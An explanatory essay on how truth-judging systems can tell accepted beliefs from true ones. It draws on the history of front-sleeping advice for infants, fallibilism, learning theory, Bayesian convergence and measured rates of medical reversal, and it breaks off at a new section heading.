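# Recognising truth when accepted beliefs may later be overturned

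## What is the difference between a true belief and an accepted one?

Epistemology is the study of knowledge, belief and evidence, including how anyone sorts claims into true and false. A truth-recognition system is any person, institution, procedure or machine that judges whether claims are true, such as a doctor or a medical journal. Its verdict at a given time may be "accepted", "rejected" or "undecided", or it may be a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Every such system has to judge on the evidence it has now, and later evidence overturns some of what it accepts. Medical advice on how babies should sleep is a well-documented case in which the mistake did serious harm.

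### The advice to lay infants on their fronts

From the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, many baby-care writers told parents to put infants to sleep on their fronts. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) traced the advice through 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. Until the mid-1950s, nearly all of them favoured the back or the side. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended the back in the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care*, but the front in the 1956 edition. By 1958 he argued that a baby on its back was more likely to choke if it vomited, and that it tended to keep its head turned the same way, which might flatten the skull. Other writers repeated these reasons, and some added that front sleeping reduced wind or made breathing easier.

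*Suffocated prone* (Högberg and Bergström, 2000), a review of the Swedish history, describes the underlying mistake as turning care routines for patients into advice for the whole population. The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts was still gaining ground in 1971, when two paediatricians argued for it at a congress in Vienna and convinced the Dutch doctors present. The Dutch cot death rate had tripled by 1986, according to *The Politics of Cot Death*, an article from the British maternity campaign group AIMS.

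One warning came in 1944, when Harold Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noted that about two-thirds of the infants thought to have suffocated had been lying face down, which was not how babies usually slept at the time. A short public campaign against putting babies to sleep on their fronts followed. Within a year the paediatrician Paul Woolley had rejected Abramson's explanation. He had covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under a rubber sheet. *Historical Perspectives* (2019), a chapter in a handbook on unexplained child deaths, documents that he also had a humane motive. Grieving parents blamed themselves, and he thought doctors had a duty to leave them with a clear conscience. In 1956 two other American doctors, Lester Adelson and Eleanor Kinney, reported on the sudden deaths of 126 small children and included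 a table showing that 65 had been lying on their fronts, but drew no conclusion from it.

Counts like these could not settle the matter without a comparison with healthy babies. By 1970, two studies had made this comparison, the first in London and the second in Northern Ireland. Gilbert and colleagues pooled their results and found that the odds of front rather than back sleeping were about three times as high among babies who died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, the sudden, unexplained death of a baby) as among healthy babies (odds ratio 2.93). The estimate was imprecise because there were so few cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 7.47, but the interval excluded 1, which would mean no difference.

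Nobody did this calculation in 1970. The Northern Irish investigator doubted his own result because it held for the babies' usual sleeping position but not for the position their parents found them in. An American researcher reported that 85% of the SIDS victims in a large study had lain on their fronts, but said, without giving control data, that other babies in the community slept the same way. Several teams collected data on sleeping position during the 1970s and early 1980s, but none published it before 1986, and the first overview of the evidence came out in 1988.

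The reversal began with Dutch doctors, in 1987 according to AIMS or 1988 according to NICHD's *Campaign History*, a timeline from the US child-health institute that led the American campaign. Britain, Australia and New Zealand followed in 1991, and the American Academy of Pediatrics in 1992. SIDS rates fell by 50–70% in many countries.

Gilbert and colleagues think that more than 10,000 babies in the UK, and at least 50,000 in the rest of Europe, the USA and Australasia, might have lived if somebody had systematically reviewed the evidence from 1970 on. The British calculation is crude, as they acknowledge. They took the rate in the year after the national campaign, 0.6 deaths per 1,000 live births, and assumed that it would have held from 1974 onwards. They attributed every death above that rate to the advice, which gave a total of 11,000 for England and Wales. The estimate also assumes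 that doctors would have acted promptly on a review of two small studies. Even if the true figure were half as large, few pieces of health advice have done as much harm.

### Truth, acceptance, support and fitness to be acted on

The claim that healthy babies are safer asleep on their fronts was as false in 1956 as it was in 1996. What doctors believed about it did not change the risk of sleeping in that position.

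An accepted claim is one that a system or a community treats as true at a given time, whether or not it is true. Spock accepted the claim about front sleeping in 1956, but a rival textbook still said in 1959 that position hardly mattered. Dutch paediatricians accepted the claim after 1971 and had dropped it by 1988, while American paediatricians did not drop it until 1992.

Some philosophers tie truth to acceptance. Sher (2017) notes in *Truth and Scientific Change* that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce linked truth to what inquirers would accept at the ideal end of inquiry. Sher herself keeps truth distinct from any such standard. The dispute matters less here than it may seem, because 1956 was not the end of inquiry, so the doctors of 1956 had accepted something untrue on Peirce's view too.

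A belief's support is how far the evidence available at a given date favours it. People can accept a belief that lacks support, or fail to accept one that has it. In 1956, the case for putting babies to sleep on their fronts was a plausible story about choking, and the case against it was some worrying counts with no comparison group. A fair-minded reader might have gone either way. By 1970 the published evidence pointed against the advice, but the advice survived for most of another two decades. The evidence was available only in the sense that it had been published, in two separate papers that nobody had put together.

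Accepting a belief can also distort the evidence for it. Once front sleeping had become the norm, parents who still put babies on their backs tended to be from families already at higher risk of SIDS for social and economic reasons, and deaths in these families made back sleeping look less safe than it was. Gilbert and colleagues suspect this explains why the pooled odds ratio for front sleeping was 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 afterwards. They allow for other explanations, such as parents misreporting a position they had since learned was dangerous.

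A claim is actionable when it is well enough supported, given the stakes, to be acted on now, and this can be true even when the evidence is weak. WHO (2022), the United Nations health agency, recommends that babies sleep on their backs for the whole first year, and in the same entry grades the certainty of the evidence as "very low". Most of the evidence is observational. *Effect of sleep position in term healthy newborns on sudden infant death* (Priyadarshi, Balachander and Sankar, 2022) reviewed 54 studies, 43 of which recorded what families did without assigning babies to a position. The recommendation is still reasonable because back sleeping has a chance of preventing deaths and its known harms are small. *Sleeping Position* (2026), a research summary from the Lullaby Trust, a British charity, reports a doubled risk of a flattened head, which is usually harmless, and a slight lag in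 development at six months that had gone by eighteen months. By the same reasoning, the weak evidence of 1970 was arguably enough for doctors to stop recommending front sleeping, even if it was not enough for them to be confident that it was dangerous.

The word "know" implies truth, whereas "accept", "believe" and "have good evidence for" do not. Nobody can know that front sleeping is safer if it is not, so a claim that later evidence shows to be false was never knowledge, however many textbooks printed it. A paediatrician of 1960 who said "we know that babies choke on their backs" was wrong both about babies and about what he knew. He could not have noticed the second mistake without noticing the first, because a false belief seems exactly like knowledge to the person who takes it for knowledge.

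The difficulty would remain even if "know" meant only "believe with good justification", whether or not the belief was true. The paediatrician might then count as having known something false, but parents wanted to know which position was safe, not which one their doctor had good reasons to recommend.

### Fallibilism and the author's preface

Fallibilism is the view that good grounds for a belief do not guarantee its truth. Peirce coined the term in the late nineteenth century. Karl Popper built a theory of science on a similar idea in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). He treated scientific claims as conjectures that have so far survived attempts to refute them but remain open to refutation. Most philosophers today are fallibilists of some sort. Fallibilism also applies to mathematics because, although a theorem cannot become false, a person checking its proof can make a mistake.

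Fallibilism differs from scepticism, which holds that knowledge, or some kind of it, is out of reach. A fallibilist can hold that people know a great deal while denying that they have a guarantee against error. Popper insisted that the possibility of error does not make the choice between theories arbitrary. Sher similarly argues that at each stage of inquiry people must hold some things fixed in order to examine others, and that they examine the fixed things later. She thinks that this produces progress without guaranteeing final, infallible knowledge.

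*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) showed that this modest attitude has an odd logical consequence. An author has checked every statement in her new book and believes each one. But readers found mistakes in all her previous books, so she writes in the preface that this one must contain an error too. She now believes every statement in the book and also believes that at least one of them is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable, and dropping any of them would seem less reasonable.

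The situation seems less strange when worked out in numbers. Suppose the book has 300 statements, the author holds each with a credence of 0.99, and their errors are independent. The chance that all 300 are true is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so she should be about 95% confident that the book contains an error. If the errors are connected, for instance because several statements rely on one bad source, that figure changes, but the expected number of false statements is still three. Her credences are consistent, but a problem arises when she turns each 0.99 into an outright belief that the statement is true.

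Philosophers disagree about what Makinson's preface paradox shows. Jacquette (2008), in *Logic of the preface paradox*, observes that many have presented it as a case in which a person may rationally hold inconsistent beliefs, though he thinks there is a simple way to avoid the inconsistency. Whoever is right, the paradox applies to ordinary cases such as a medical textbook or the whole body of claims that a profession accepts. The profession's members can be nearly certain that some of what they accept is false and still have good reason to keep each particular claim.

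### When a verdict changes

Not every change of verdict exposes an error of this sort. Infant sleep supplies an example of each main kind.

The switch from front to back was a reversal, meaning a revision in which people find that an accepted claim is false, or that an accepted practice is useless or harmful.

A refinement narrows or corrects a claim but keeps most of what people used it for. In 1992 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs or sides. In 1996 it asked for babies to lie "wholly on their backs", and by 2000 it was warning that side sleeping carried its own risk. The main message, to keep babies off their fronts, didn't change. The line between refinement and reversal is blurred. For a parent who had followed the earlier advice by choosing the side, the correction was a small reversal, and Lullaby Trust cites an analysis that put the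 extra risk of side sleeping at 36%.

Sometimes people stop accepting a claim because the world has changed. In 1989, about 2 in every 1,000 babies born in the UK died of sudden infant death syndrome; the figure is now about 0.3. Anyone who gives the old number as today's rate is wrong, but the people who accepted it in 1989 were right, and it is still true that the rate in 1989 was about 2 per 1,000.

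Terms and their definitions also change. The term SIDS dates from 1969, and it became a registrable cause of death in Britain in 1971. The 1989 NICHD definition requires an autopsy, an examination of the death scene and a review of the clinical history before a death counts as SIDS. Recorded rates can therefore change because doctors classify deaths differently. *The changing concept of sudden infant death syndrome* (2005), a statement by the American Academy of Pediatrics, suggests that some of the latest fall in the American rate may have come from doctors coding deaths under other causes.

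A system can handle most changes in the world and in language by attaching a date and a definition to each claim, so that it can keep the old claim and add a new one beside it. Refinements cause more trouble, but people who relied on the earlier version were mostly well served. Reversals are the problem here, because the old claim was false even with its date and definition, and people acted on it.

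It can take years to tell whether a word's meaning has changed or an accepted belief is wrong. When recorded SIDS deaths rose in Britain, observers thought doctors were using the new name for deaths they had once blamed on respiratory illness. The explanation was reasonable, but clear evidence that the incidence had truly risen appeared only in the 1990s. The suspected change in meaning had helped to hide the need to overturn an accepted belief.

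### The problem

Every claim that a system accepts on a given date has passed the system's tests, whatever they are. The preface argument gives good reason to expect that some of these claims are false. The tests cannot separate the accepted falsehoods from the accepted truths, because both have passed.

In 1958, Spock gave two reasons against laying babies on their backs. He said they were more likely to choke on vomit and that their heads could become flattened. The second claim was broadly right, but the Lullaby Trust reports that no research has found the increased risk of choking. Both claims had much the same support, a plausible mechanism and clinical opinion, so a reader who trusted the tests of the day had no reason to accept one and reject the other.

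The tests of 1958 were poor. A comparison with healthy babies would have exposed the bad advice, and a system that can run better tests should use them. Better tests lower the share of falsehoods among the claims it accepts, by an amount that has to be estimated from the record of past reversals. But once the system adopts them, every claim it accepts has passed them, including the false ones that remain. Proofs show that, for many questions, no procedure can recognise when its verdict has become final.

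Degrees of belief are useful, but they do not show which accepted beliefs are false. If a system is well calibrated, about 99% of the claims it holds with 99% confidence are true. Among a hundred such claims, it should expect one to be false, but it has the same confidence in that claim as in the others.

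## Can a system know that a verdict is final?

In 1965 the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the mathematician Mark Gold each published a study of procedures that may change their answer. An ordinary decision procedure stops after a finite time, and its user then knows that the answer is final. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, allowed a procedure to switch between "yes" and "no" any finite number of times, without requiring a way to tell whether the last switch had happened. Someone who always trusts the latest answer will make a finite number of mistakes and end up with the right one, but even then, as Putnam put it, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

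A mind change is a switch from one verdict to another. A procedure converges in the limit if it reaches the right verdict after finitely many mind changes and keeps it, whether or not anyone can tell that the last change has happened.

### The halting example

The halting problem asks whether a given computer program will ever stop running. A simple machine can answer it in the limit by running the program one step at a time and printing "never halts" after each step. If the program stops, the machine prints "halts" and keeps that verdict. The machine is right from the start about a program that runs forever. If a program stops at its millionth step, the machine is wrong until then and right from then on. It changes its verdict at most once.

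Consider two programs that search through the whole numbers and halt if they find what they are looking for. One looks for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem. The other looks for four positive fifth powers that add up to a fifth power, which Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 to be impossible. After the programs had checked every number up to 100, the machine would print "never halts" for both. That verdict is right for Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, but wrong for Euler's conjecture, because in 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. The machine's output up to 100 does not distinguish the two cases.

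No computable rule can signal, for every program, that the machine's verdict is final. Suppose one could, by turning on a light that always came on eventually and never came on too early. We could then find out whether any program halts by starting the machine, waiting for the light and reading the verdict. That would be a decision procedure for the halting problem, and Alan Turing's work of 1936 shows that no such procedure exists.

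The usual proof starts from the assumption that some tester always decides correctly whether a program halts. A programmer could then write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and uses the tester to find out whether that program halts when it runs on its own text. The contrary program runs for ever if the tester's answer is "halts", and stops if the answer is "never halts". When the contrary program runs on its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so there can be no such tester, and no such light.

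No computable rule can mark the final verdict for every program, but some final verdicts can be marked. The verdict "halts" is always final, and the machine can mark it as such. "Never halts" is sometimes provably final too. This is true of the program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, though we know it from Wiles's proof and not from running the program.

Putnam also studied questions that a machine can settle by changing its answer at most a fixed number of times. One change is enough to settle whether a program halts. The question "Does program A halt while program B runs for ever?" may take two. The machine starts with "no", switches to "yes" if A halts, and goes back to "no" if B halts as well. Knowing the maximum tells a user that the verdict is final only once the machine has made all the changes allowed. In this example that happens at the second switch,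 but if the right answer is "yes", the second switch never comes and the user keeps waiting for it.

Even trial and error cannot settle some questions. Putnam worked out exactly which ones it can settle, and they do not include whether a program halts on every possible input, roughly because the answer has to be reconsidered with each new input.

### What finite evidence can settle

Formal learning theory applies the same analysis to questions about the world. Kevin Kelly published a book on it in 1996, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the relevant definitions, in which observations arrive one at a time without end.

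A claim is verifiable if, whenever it is true, a finite number of observations will prove it, and refutable if, whenever it is false, a finite number of observations will disprove it. A decidable claim is both. A claim is decidable in the limit if some method settles on the right verdict about it whatever the observations turn out to be, even if no observation ever proves or disproves it.

| Kind of claim | Example | When an inquirer can know that the verdict is final |
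|---|---|---|
| Verifiable only | Some raven is not black | On seeing a raven of another colour; never, if the claim is false |
| Refutable only | All ravens are black | On seeing a raven of another colour; never, if the claim is true |
| Decidable | The first raven is black | On seeing the first raven |
| Decidable in the limit only | All but finitely many swans are white | Never |

Finite data cannot verify a universal law. Suppose an ornithologist has seen a thousand ravens, all black. Her data fit a world in which every raven is black, and they fit equally well a world in which the next raven is white. If she announced that she had proved the law, she would be wrong in the second world, and the same is true for any other number of ravens. But a single white raven refutes the law, and no later raven can undo that. "This program never halts" has the same structure, since it is a claim about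 every step of the program.

The encyclopedia entry compares two ways of investigating whether all ravens are black. A bold ornithologist accepts that they are after seeing the first black one, and drops the claim only if she sees a counterexample. A sceptical one accepts only what his observations entail. The bold method reaches the right answer in every possible world, with at most one change of mind. The sceptic never makes a mistake, but if all ravens are black, he never answers the question. The bold ornithologist may have been right for decades without knowing it because, in William James's phrase, "no bell tolls" when inquiry reaches the truth.

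The problem is harder if we know only that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. Every finite sample fits both hypotheses, including one of 100 white swans and 50 black ones. The bold method fails here because an inquirer who accepts that nearly all swans are white, and waits for a refutation, can treat every black swan as another exception and be wrong for ever. A better rule is to switch hypotheses whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far are of the other colour. This rule converges on the truth because the exceptions eventually run out. But a long run of white swans can precede a longer run of black ones, and so on, so the number of switches has no upper limit and the inquirer cannot tell from it whether she has finished.

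A general theorem covers both examples. A method can find the right hypothesis in the limit if and only if each hypothesis is equivalent to a finite or infinite list of refutable claims joined by "or". "All but finitely many swans are white" meets this condition because it amounts to "at most one swan is black, or at most two are, or at most three are", and so on. Finding enough black swans would refute any given claim on the list.

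All of this depends on background assumptions. If the ornithologist knew that there were exactly 500 ravens and could examine each one, "all ravens are black" would be decidable, though she could be only as certain of the answer as she was of her count. In other cases even endless data are not enough. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that some rival theories of how the mind divides into modules would fit every possible observation of how healthy and brain-damaged people respond to stimuli.

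No method can signal that its verdict is final, but some methods are better than others. Suppose a bold ornithologist accepts the law that all ravens are black until he sees a counterexample. He changes his mind at most once, and only if the law is false. A second ornithologist sees only black ravens but insists that some raven is not black. If he keeps seeing black ravens, he must eventually accept the law, or he will never reach the right answer if it is true. A white raven may then force him back to his original view. He has now changed his mind twice, and Konstantin Genin and Kelly call the first change regressive because it abandoned a truth for a falsehood.

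Most medical claims are statistical, and no finite set of observations strictly contradicts them. Any number of deaths was logically possible under the rule that front sleeping is safer for babies, so observations could not refute it as they can a law about ravens. Genin and Kelly therefore require only that a method's chance of giving the right verdict approach 100% as the sample grows. Many methods can meet this standard, for example in testing whether a coin is fair, but the chance need not rise steadily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a test with a 90% chance of recognising an effective vaccine in a trial of 1,000 patients but only 80% in a trial of 1,500. Genin showed in 2018 that common statistical tests are liable to such drops, and that statisticians can keep them small in many situations. A larger study usually gives a better verdict, but a verdict is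 not final because it is more recent.

### Expected revisions average out

Someone who holds credences instead of flat verdicts might hope to do better, since she can say how likely she thinks a revision is. Bayesians hold that when she learns some evidence, her new credence in a claim should equal her earlier credence in it given that evidence. This is only one of several rules for changing beliefs, but it implies that, before the evidence arrives, her current credence equals the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

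Suppose a doctor is 90% confident that a treatment works. A test will come out positive with a chance of 0.8 if it works and 0.3 if it does not. Out of 1,000 such treatments, 900 work, and 720 of these test positive. Of the 100 that do not work, 30 test positive. So there are 750 positive results, and in 720 of them, or 96%, the treatment works. Of the 250 negative results, 180 belong to treatments that work, or 72%. The doctor will therefore move to 0.96 or to 0.72, and the average is

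0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90.

The rule holds for any test, because multiplying the chance of each result by her credence after seeing it gives the chance that the result occurs and the claim is true. Adding these products over all the results gives the chance that the claim is true, which is her original credence.

The doctor is certain that her credence is about to change. She thinks it will probably rise, since a positive result is three times as likely as a negative one. But a positive result would raise it by only 6 points, while a negative one would lower it by 18, so the expected change is zero and she has no reason to adjust her credence beforehand. If she expected the evidence to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident. A coherent system can therefore know that it will revise a verdict without being able to make the revision in advance.

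### How often confidence should collapse

The same reasoning limits how often credences should fall sharply. Suppose a well-calibrated system holds 1,000 claims at a credence of 0.95, so about 50 of them are false. If a claim's credence later drops to 0.5 or below, then when it first does so, the claim is at least as likely to be false as true. At least half of the claims that drop this far should therefore be false. Since only about 50 claims are false, no more than about 100 of the 1,000, or 10%, can drop this far.

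In general, let p be the present credence in a claim, q some lower credence, and F the event that the credence ever falls to q or below. When it first does, the chance that the claim is false is at least 1 − q. So the chance that F happens and the claim is false is at least (1 − q) times the chance of F. But it cannot be more than the chance that the claim is false at all, which is 1 − p. Therefore:

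chance of F ≤ (1 − p) / (1 − q).

A claim held at 0.99 has at most a 2% chance of ever falling to 0.5, and at most about a 1.1% chance of falling to 0.1. A system that gets little new evidence should see fewer falls. A fall also may not lead to a reversal. Of the 100 claims that might drop from 0.95 to 0.5, as many as half could be true claims that met misleading evidence and will later recover.

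The limit makes it possible to check a system for overconfidence before the truth of its claims is settled. Suppose an agency reviews 200 claims that it once held at 95% and finds that its credence in 50 of them, or 25%, has since fallen to 50% or lower. Its original credences allowed for at most 10%. If the claims were independent, bad luck is an implausible explanation, and the agency was overconfident. If 40 of the 50 relied on the same faulty instrument, the evidence of overconfidence is weaker, because the agency may have made one large mistake rather than 40 small ones. A low number of falls proves little, because an agency that ignores new evidence never lowers its credences.

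The formula describes what a system should expect given its own credences, which may leave out the truth. Suppose a gambler is sure that a fair coin is biased, either 70% towards heads or 70% towards tails, and gives the heads bias a credence of 0.95. Her odds on it start at 19 to 1. Each head multiplies them by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so her credence falls below 0.5 once there have been four more tails than heads. She calculates about an 8% chance that this will ever happen, which is within the limit. The true chance is 100%, because a fair coin tossed indefinitely will eventually produce four more tails than heads. Her confidence will then keep recovering and collapsing, because she gave the true hypothesis no credence and is choosing between two false ones.

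A wider prior would have saved the gambler, but a scientist can't always widen the prior to include the true theory, because that theory may be one nobody has thought of.

### Belot's objection

Bayesians can prove that, under broad conditions, a person who revises her credences by their rule is certain in advance that she will converge to the truth about a claim in the long run, provided that the whole infinite sequence of evidence would settle it. Results of this type go back to Leonard Savage in 1954. Many Bayesians count them as a strength of the theory, but *Pride and Probability* recounts that several critics regard them as its weak point.

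The best-known version of the criticism is in Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). In his example, an observer sees an endless string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole string is periodic, meaning that it repeats some block forever. The digits might record, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the planet's centre. Any finite stretch of digits could belong to either a periodic or a non-periodic string. Belot sets a low standard for success. The observer's credence that the string is periodic must eventually stay at or above 0.5 if it is periodic, and below 0.5 if it isn't.

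Belot calls an observer open-minded if no finite amount of data ever fixes her on one side of 0.5 for good. Such an observer can be made to change sides forever. Whenever her credence is at or above 0.5, some continuation of the digits will push it below, and a further continuation will bring it back up. Closed-minded observers fail differently, because some finite amount of data fixes them on one side while the answer is still open. Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many strings. For open-minded priors, he proves that failure is typical in the topological sense, meaning that the strings on which the prior succeeds form a negligibly small set. Yet each of these priors assigns a total probability of zero to the strings on which it fails.

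Belot acknowledges that non-Bayesian methods fail too. No method gets every string right, so in the terms of learning theory the question is not decidable even in the limit. He objects to the certainty required of Bayesians. A Bayesian must be as sure of success here as when estimating the bias of a coin, which is a far easier task. Even if she studies her prior and sees that it fails on a vast range of strings, she must assign zero probability to having met one of them.

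Belot argues that a Bayesian can't dismiss these strings as sceptical fantasies, like the idea that life is a dream, because the observer sees every digit correctly and evidence eventually rules out each particular wrong string.

In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues attack typicality instead. They argue that anyone who used the topological standard to guide belief would need extreme opinions of their own, for example about whether observed frequencies settle down in the long run. The objection has force, because in a topologically typical sequence of heads and tails the proportion of heads never settles, and few people who toss coins expect that. Kadane and his colleagues would rather measure modesty by whether people with rival opinions let new facts resolve their disputes.

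Simon Huttegger, a philosopher of science, has replied that most of the worry disappears if one reads convergence as a statement about very large but finite numbers of observations. After any finite number of observations, a Bayesian is usually less than certain that she is close to the truth, which leaves her some room for modesty. She becomes certain only in the infinite limit, which no observer reaches.

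Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, accepts that it should be rational to doubt that one's own beliefs will converge on the truth. He identifies the assumption that rules out this doubt as countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. The convergence theorems need this rule. Some Bayesians reject it for other reasons, and Belot's argument has no force against them. Critics object that, without the rule, credences can converge to certainty in something false.

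Huttegger's reply seems the most useful for anyone who has to act within a lifetime. But none of the replies would help a system recognise a final verdict. A Bayesian who is certain that she will converge was already certain before she saw any evidence, and will be just as certain after a million observations. She therefore cannot use her certainty to judge how close she is to converging.

### Knowing that one knows

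Some philosophers hold the KK thesis, which says that a person who knows something is always in a position to know that she knows it. Jaakko Hintikka defended a version of it in 1962. If the thesis is true, it might seem to provide the missing signal, since anyone who knew a claim could also find out that the verdict on it was final.

In 2000, Timothy Williamson gave the most influential argument against the KK thesis, which holds that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. The argument runs roughly as follows. A man looks at a distant tree that happens to be 2,000 centimetres tall. He can't judge its height exactly, but he knows that it isn't 100 centimetres. His eyesight is too rough to tell apart heights that differ by one centimetre, so if the tree were 101 centimetres tall, he would not know that it wasn't 100. Suppose he knows this. By the KK thesis, he also knows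 that he knows the tree isn't 100 centimetres tall. He can therefore deduce that it isn't 101 centimetres either, because if it were, he would not know that it wasn't 100. By repeating this step, he can rule out 102, 103 and eventually 2,000. He would then know that the tree is not 2,000 centimetres tall, which is impossible because it is.

At least one of the assumptions must be false, and Williamson thinks it is the KK thesis. Philosophers still dispute this. Defenders of the thesis can reply that the man does not know the limits of his eyesight at every step, or that a chain of 1,900 deductions need not preserve knowledge even if each one looks sound.

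Even if the KK thesis is true, it does not provide a signal that a verdict is final. If all ravens are black and the bold ornithologist believes it, then on some accounts of knowledge she knows it, because it is true and no later evidence will make her give it up. She also understands her own method, so she can work out that she will never change her mind, and perhaps she knows that too. But if a white raven were going to turn up next year, she would have the same observations now, reason in the same way and be just as confident that her verdict was final. Under the KK thesis, people are guaranteed to know that they know something only if they already know it, and the paediatrician of 1960 who thought he knew about choking would have believed that he met this condition.

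### Which verdicts a system can mark as final

Given its background assumptions, a system can mark many verdicts as final. It can do so when a counterexample has refuted a universal law, when a program has halted, or when it has changed its mind about a question as many times as it could need to. It can also mark mathematical results as final once they are proved, barring mistakes in checking. Most claims that medicine and science accept cannot be marked as final in this way, because they are universal or statistical claims that have survived so far. For many of them, there are methods that will converge on the truth, and a system with good credences can limit how often it should expect its confidence to collapse. But the system has no general way to tell when it has reached the truth, and no theorem gives the share of surviving claims that will later be overturned.

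## How often is accepted knowledge overturned?

Researchers have tried to measure how often accepted claims are overturned, mostly in medicine, with some work in social science and physics. Their estimates range from under 4% to about half. Much of that variation comes from which claims they counted and how they defined "overturned".

### Highly cited clinical studies

*Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (2005), by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, examined the 49 studies of treatments and preventive measures that had appeared in leading medical journals between 1990 and 2003 and had more than 1,000 citations each. Of these, 45 claimed that the intervention worked. For each claim, Ioannidis looked for other research on the same question that was better controlled or of comparable size. He counted a claim as contradicted if that research found the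 intervention ineffective, and as "initially stronger" if the benefit turned out to be half as large or less, short-lived, or limited to certain settings.

Later research contradicted 7 of the 45 claims (16%) and found another 7 too strong (16%). It confirmed 20 (44%), and nobody had adequately retested the other 11 (24%).

Five of the six studies that had not assigned patients at random proved wrong or overstated, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials. One of the five, the Nurses' Health Study, followed 48,470 women and reported in 1991 that those who took hormones after the menopause had less heart disease. In 2002 a randomised trial of 16,608 women found that combined hormone therapy raised the risk.

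A study can be widely cited without its claim being accepted, because some researchers cite a study to criticise it. Ioannidis also checked 49 less-cited articles from the same journals and years. Of the 38 that reported positive findings, later research contradicted 2 and found 8 overstated. The combined share of contradicted and overstated findings did not differ significantly from that among the highly cited studies.

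*Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* (Gonçalves da Costa, Neves and Amaral, 2024) found that 20 of 24 retested studies held up, or 83%, compared with 59% of the retested studies in the 2005 sample. The difference is weak evidence that medicine has improved, because the older sample included observational studies that randomised trials later contradicted, while the newer sample of retested studies had none. When the researchers left the observational studies out of the 2005 sample and asked only whether the retest found a statistically significant effect, both samples gave 87%. They counted a later study as a retest only if it closely matched the original's patients, treatment, comparison and outcome, so 65 of their 89 studies had no retest.

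Later evidence has disagreed less often with trials chosen for their usefulness to family doctors. According to a summary in Physician's Weekly, *Evidence reversals in primary care research* compared 408 trials that a daily bulletin had picked between 2002 and 2005 with the advice in a clinical reference work in 2019. Two physicians judged that the later evidence disagreed with the trial in 35 cases, or 9%.

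### Practices that doctors already used

*A decade of reversal* (2013) examined medical practices already in use, rather than highly cited studies, which may be new and may never have changed what doctors do. Vinay Prasad and colleagues read every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of these (40%), the practice proved no better than a lesser treatment, which they counted as a reversal. Another 138 (38%) reaffirmed the practice, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive.

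Advisory Board (2013), a healthcare research company, opened its report on this work by claiming that "about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective". But the 40% is a share of only the practices that researchers chose to test and whose results one journal chose to publish. Large trials are expensive, and researchers seldom run one on a practice that nobody doubts, so the study does not show how many current practices are ineffective.

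Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search and found 396 reversals. These made up 6% of the 7,036 articles they screened, 13% of the 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice, and 24% of the 1,644 trials that tested an established practice. Only the 24% is comparable with Prasad's 40%, because a trial of a new drug cannot reverse an old practice. The rate in cancer medicine also depends on which trials are counted. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals in leading oncology journals between 2009 and 2018, which is 4% of all the randomised trials but 13% of the 495 that tested established practices.

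These counts also depend on a broad definition of reversal. Some of the 396 cases are clear reversals. Stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots, but a trial of about 2,500 patients found clots in 10% of those who wore them and 10.5% of those who did not. The stockings also caused more adverse events, affecting 5% of wearers compared with 1% of non-wearers.

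Other reversals are less secure. One trial of yearly mammograms for 160,921 women in their forties found 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer in the screened group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 34% fewer deaths to 4% more, so the difference was not statistically significant, but the trial did not rule out a benefit. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted it as a reversal of the advice to screen at that age. In 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening every two years from the age of 40.

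Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked their list against systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. The reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive on 109, while 78 had no review. Counting only the confirmed reversals would lower the reversal rate among tested practices from 24% to about 13%.

### Tested practices and all the others

Suppose that doctors use 10,000 practices, and that researchers test the 1,000 they most doubt and find 400 of them useless. The reversal rate in these trials is 40%, but the share of all practices that are useless also depends on the 9,000 that weren't tested. If 5% of those (450) are useless, the overall share is 8.5%. If 20% (1,800) are useless, it is 22%. Without any information about the untested practices, the overall share could be anywhere from 4% to 94%.

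Researchers tend to test the practices they doubt, and these are probably more likely to fail, so the tested practices are probably worse than average. But people may not doubt the worst practices. In 1970, nobody had run a trial of putting babies to sleep on their fronts, and few of the people recommending it thought it needed one.

The estimated error rate for intensive care practices depends heavily on whether untested practices are counted. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* describes a study by Niven and colleagues of 158 practices. Researchers had repeated the original trial for only 66 of them, and in 56% of those 66 the repeat was inconsistent with the original. Gonçalves da Costa and colleagues report the same work as showing that 22% of interventions were contradicted, because they divide by all the practices, including the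 58% that nobody had challenged. The 22% figure would be the true error rate only if every unchallenged practice were sound.

### Recommendations and conclusions followed over time

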